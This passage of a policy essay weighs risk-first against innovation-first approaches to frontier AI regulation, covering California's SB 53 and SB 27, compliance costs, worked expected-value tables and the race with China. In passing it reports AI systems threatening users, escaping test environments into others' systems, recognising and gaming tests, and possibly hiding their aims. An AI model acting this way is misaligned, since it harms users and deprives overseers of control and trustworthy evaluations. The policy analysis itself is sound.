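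Hours are also easy to inflate. Better measures would be the share of serious flaws that a company finds before outsiders do, and the time between an incident and its discovery. An outside team could also spend the same number of days attacking each company's new models, and see whether it finds fewer flaws over time in those from companies covered by a mandate. These measures require internal records or access to models, which the EU's AI Office can demand but California can't under SB 53.

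## Should AI policy put risk first?

It will take years to learn whether mandates change how companies test their models, and legislators have to decide before then. Some want to impose duties on developers before anyone has proved that AI causes serious damage, while others would let companies build and sell AI freely until there is such proof.

### The risk-first argument

A risk-first approach puts finding and reducing serious harm ahead of speeding up the development and use of AI. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

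1. Frontier models could cause some harms that are severe and hard to reverse.
2. Developers would bear only part of the cost of these harms, so they have too little reason to prevent them.
3. Developers know more about their models' dangers than officials or the public do.
4. Testing models and sharing the results costs little compared with the harm this might prevent.
5. Governments should therefore impose these duties before there is proof of damage.

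*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this case. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly. It called for safety standards, reports to regulators and ways of enforcing both, possibly including licences. It described self-regulation as an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

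A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing illustrates the second premise. Basu reports that the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a $2 trillion company caused $5 trillion in damage, other people would bear at least $3 trillion of it.

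The third premise is weaker. If dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers may not know about them either. That is a better reason to make companies run new tests than to make them share what they already know.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that waiting for conclusive evidence "is not a viable option for severe harms". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) But the researchers would put off addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the AI abilities involved.

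Some supporters now want governments to slow AI down as well as test it. On 7 December 2026 California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which is still only a proposal. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main limits, which would start in April 2027:

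- a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research and development
- a waiting period after each change to a model, during which the developer could sell the model but not use it to automate its own research

Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could "meaningfully slow down AI development". They also advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, could be less than a year away.

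### Risk-based laws and the precautionary principle

A "risk-based" law scales duties to risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts heavy duties on hiring tools and almost none on spam filters. Scaling duties this way determines which companies face the most duties, but it is only weak evidence of how a government weighs safety against speed. A government that cares mostly about growth could pass a risk-based law to leave nearly every company alone.

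A risk-first approach is also milder than a strict precautionary principle, which would forbid a model's release until its developer had shown it to be safe. Red-teaming can't show that a model is safe, so the strict principle would amount to a ban. Anderljung and colleagues expected that developers could often release a model with suitable safeguards, and they warned against overregulation as well as delay.

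Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, came close to the strict version after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026. He described a possible order under which models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order that Trump signed in June was much weaker and applied only to companies that volunteered.

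### The innovation-first argument

Supporters of an innovation-first approach point out that delay also causes deaths. If better AI tools eventually prevented 100,000 deaths a year, a one-month delay in their use would lead to more than 8,000 preventable deaths. These deaths are hard to see because nobody knows which patients would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. The public blames regulators for disasters but rarely for delays, so regulators tend to be too cautious. Slower economic growth also leaves people poorer for as long as it lasts.

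Early rules may also require the wrong things. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that policymakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, a rule for AI models would impose costs without protecting anyone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado as part of a broad group that wants evidence first, including Gavin Newsom, who wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

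Mandates may hurt small and open-weight developers most. Omaar (2024) responded to the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warning that compute thresholds "could burden open-source projects, hindering innovation" while missing some high-performing models. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use them or take them back, so requiring it to do either would effectively ban publishing them.

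Another argument against putting risk first is that rivals abroad won't wait. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes winning the race with China as the aim of the administration's AI policy. The best version of this argument is about safety as well as power. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the same dangerous models will arrive slightly later, from companies that American law can't reach.

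Supporters of this approach can still believe that AI can cause harm. The Action Plan also calls for better evaluations and constant vigilance against misuse and theft. Supporters can consistently want the government to study frontier models closely while opposing most duties on the companies that build them.

### Preparing society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both camps often pay too little attention to what happens after a model is built. They launched a non-profit research organisation, STABL, to study the human and organisational bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects. In their view, many AI executives assume that superintelligence would remove these bottlenecks, and some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing model development.

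Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Optimists predict that AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but ask how to make trials faster. If trials are the bottleneck, releasing a model a month late may delay a cure by much less than a month, and the figure of 8,000 lives would be too high. Bottlenecks limit some dangers too, since a would-be poisoner with good instructions still needs materials and skill.

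Narayanan and Kapoor's argument builds on their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They now expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely on controlling a few developers. They favour a mix of defences and argue that resilience, the most neglected of them, "must become central". Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance through well-maintained hospital computers or early detection of new diseases.

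Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar complaint about spending: institutions get a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable. Some money is now moving in that direction. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for making society more resilient to AI, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

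The main difficulty with resilience is that a country can take years to replace old software in its hospitals and water plants, while developers release new models every few months. Defenders also need to know what to prepare for. Under Trump's Order 14409, operators of critical infrastructure can get early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, but only if somebody has tested the model and found those abilities. Building resilience therefore requires much of the information that a testing mandate would provide. The case for resilience is a stronger argument against relying on model controls alone than against having them.

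### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities improve quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess, so governments risk acting too early or too late. The Google DeepMind researchers, who favour precaution, concede that measures based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

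California's SB 53 attempts a middle course, because legislators can use what companies disclose to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* treats the law as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

Casper and colleagues defend this kind of law against people who want evidence first. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. If a government refuses to require disclosure until it has evidence, it may never get the evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore list 15 goals for rules that would help governments and researchers find and study AI's risks.

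The two sides of this debate are fairly close. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Bommasani, argued that the evidence should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt a "highly committal policy". The group also supported a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no specific role. A duty to publish test results commits a government to little, because the government can repeal it and companies can keep selling their models.

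Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the middle course does too little about risk. SB 53 makes companies assess catastrophic risk but doesn't require them to reduce it, so the group thinks the law "falls far short" of protecting the public. A transparency law can provide the evidence for a stricter one, but it may not prevent a disaster before the stricter law passes.

### How likely and how reversible are the harms?

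Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of some dangers. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI companies also found criminals and government-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 showed that models can get out of a test environment and into other people's systems.

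All this makes a catastrophe more plausible but doesn't show how probable one is. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and no model has yet caused mass casualties. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested". Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

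Casper and colleagues respond with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. A record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event, especially when each new model differs from the last. But missing data isn't evidence that the risk is high either. Anyone who supports or opposes a rule because of its likely effect on catastrophes is relying on a rough estimate of their probability, whether or not they state it.

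Part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could automate AI research. Mowshowitz thinks this could happen within a year. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should help show who is right.

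Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody can recall published or stolen weights. This is a reason to act before release, at least for open-weight models and for security against theft.

AI rules, by contrast, have been easy to reverse. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. This weakens the argument that early rules become permanent, though repealing a rule can't undo the harm it has already caused, such as deaths from a delayed treatment.

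### What compliance costs

Few estimates exist of what frontier rules cost, and none of those below includes lost lives or lost growth. Three come from articles by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. Earlier work by the same author found that language models' estimates were often similar to official ones, but with higher ongoing costs. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* discusses California's estimate for risk assessments under its privacy law, and AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* covers AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The other figures come from the Federal Register and an analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature.

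| Rule | Who pays | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration's proposed reporting rule | All covered developers together | 5,000 hours a year | Official estimate; up to 15 companies |
| New York RAISE Act | One developer | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Language models' reading of the act |
| California SB 53 | State Department of Justice | Low millions of dollars a year | Official estimate for an earlier version of the bill |
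| Risk assessments under California's privacy law | Thousands of businesses | 120 hours each; $89 million in total in the low scenario | Official estimate after interviews with industry |
| California AB 1018 | State agencies and courts | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the courts | State bodies' own estimates |

The privacy estimate uses an average wage of $56.40 an hour and a lawyer's wage of $100.61. If lawyers did all the work under the RAISE Act, the highest estimate would come to:

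2,810 × $100.61 ≈ $283,000

That is about 0.06% of $500 million, the revenue above which the act's main duties apply. It is also tiny compared with the cost of building a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. The paperwork would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a $300 million programme. This supports Belfield's expectation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that compliance would cost a small fraction of development.

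The wages leave out overheads, and language models may be bad at assessing legal work, so the true cost could be several times higher. Even ten times the estimate would be under 1% of a $300 million programme.

The number of companies a law covers matters more than the cost per company. A privacy risk assessment costs a business $6,768 (120 × $56.40), much less than compliance with the RAISE Act. But if all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law had to do one, the total would be about $354 million. The complaint about cost is therefore stronger against broad laws on automated decisions than against frontier laws, which cover only a few companies.

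Waiting could cost developers far more than paperwork. If a new model would earn an extra $1 billion a year, keeping it off the market for 30 days would cost:

$1 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $82 million

That is about 290 times the highest paperwork estimate. None of the three state frontier laws makes a developer wait, but an approval system would, so the low estimated cost of disclosure isn't evidence that approval would also be cheap.

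### How the answer turns on the probability

A rule is worth having, in money terms, if the damage it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

expected saving = yearly chance of a catastrophe × share of the risk removed × damage

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage. A disclosure rule costs $10 million a year across the industry and removes 1% of the risk, because publicity makes companies somewhat more careful. A rule that makes every model wait for government testing costs $2 billion a year, mostly through delay, and removes 20% of the risk. All these figures are assumptions. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the testing rule would save:

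0.01 × 0.20 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

This just covers its cost. With other probabilities, the expected saving minus the cost would be:

| Assumed chance of a catastrophe each year | Disclosure rule | Testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | –$9 million | –$1.98 billion |
| 0.1% | $0 | –$1.8 billion |
| 0.5% | +$40 million | –$1 billion |
| 1% | +$90 million | $0 |
| 5% | +$490 million | +$8 billion |

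People who agree about everything else could still vote differently if they disagree about the chance. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose both rules. At 0.5%, only the disclosure rule is worthwhile, and at 5%, the testing rule is much better than the disclosure rule.

The result is just as sensitive to the share of the risk that a rule removes, which nobody has measured. If testing removed 2% of the risk instead of 20%, it would break even only at a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe. The break-even chance would also be 10% if delay cost society $20 billion a year, a figure an innovation-first economist might put on lost medical progress. On the other side, the example ignores that disclosure helps governments estimate the probability of catastrophe. It also treats all harm as money, which makes little sense for a disaster that nobody survives.

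### Would rules help China catch up?

No good study shows how much rules for frontier AI slow a country's AI development. Simple comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rules, because countries also differ in their access to chips, money and researchers. China is a poor guide to the effect of requiring tests for dangerous abilities. Its developers compete near the frontier even though public chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch, but that assessment mostly concerns what chatbots say.

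Current American state laws probably slow developers very little. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and that the modest ones that became law match what the industry was already doing.

A stricter rule's effect would depend on what it delayed. Suppose the American lead over China is eight months, as in CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and American developers produce a new generation of models every six months. Suppose also that a law requires a one-month wait for each generation. If the wait applies only to public release, developers can use the new model internally and keep working on the next one. Their releases would then always be about a month late, or an eighth of the lead.

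If the law also stops American developers from using the new model for research during that month, as SB 27 would, each generation could take seven months instead of six. After four generations, they could have lost four months, or half their lead. This estimate is a maximum, since researchers can do other useful work while they wait. But it shows why the China argument is much stronger against SB 27 than against a short test before release.

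Some safety requirements may even protect America's lead over China. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require developers to protect their models' weights. A Chinese company or spy agency that stole the weights of a leading American model would quickly catch up.

Opponents can reply that light rules usually become stricter. California passed SB 53 in 2025. In December 2026 its legislators introduced SB 27, along with AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. None of these new bills has passed, but a developer planning several years ahead has some reason to expect stricter rules to follow a transparency law. Supporters of the middle course would reply that the 2026 incidents justified revisiting the rules, and that the purpose of SB 53 was to learn from experience.

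### Does waiting produce better rules?

Regulators normally come late. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, says American meatpacking and coal mining went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation imposed order. Waiting let officials see what went wrong and write rules for real hazards.

The same history also shows the harm that waiting can do. In the decade before 1910, accidents killed more than 2,000 American coal miners a year. Congress then created the Bureau of Mines to study the problem, but federal inspectors had no right to enter a mine until 1941. That is an uncomfortable precedent for laws that require developers to share information but don't let officials inspect anything.

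Companies can also use calls for more evidence to delay rules they dislike. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. They add that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that their article did not originally disclose. This is a reason to check such arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. In 1965, the evidence on smoking was far stronger than the evidence on AI catastrophes is now.

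Waiting helps only if better evidence arrives in time. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that preparing for a loss of control would take a lot of advance work. If AI improved very quickly and models often hid their real aims, there might be too little time for that work once the danger was clear. Some evidence is also getting harder to collect. Models increasingly recognise tests and, as Bengio and colleagues report, exploit loopholes in them, so a government that starts testing in five years may learn less from each test.

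California's experience suggests that a transparency law has to be fairly demanding to produce the evidence legislators need for later laws, since the best-known incidents of 2026 apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. A law that required reports of near-misses and let officials inspect the underlying records would burden developers more than SB 53 does. But it would not require them to delay releases, and it would give legislators evidence while they waited.
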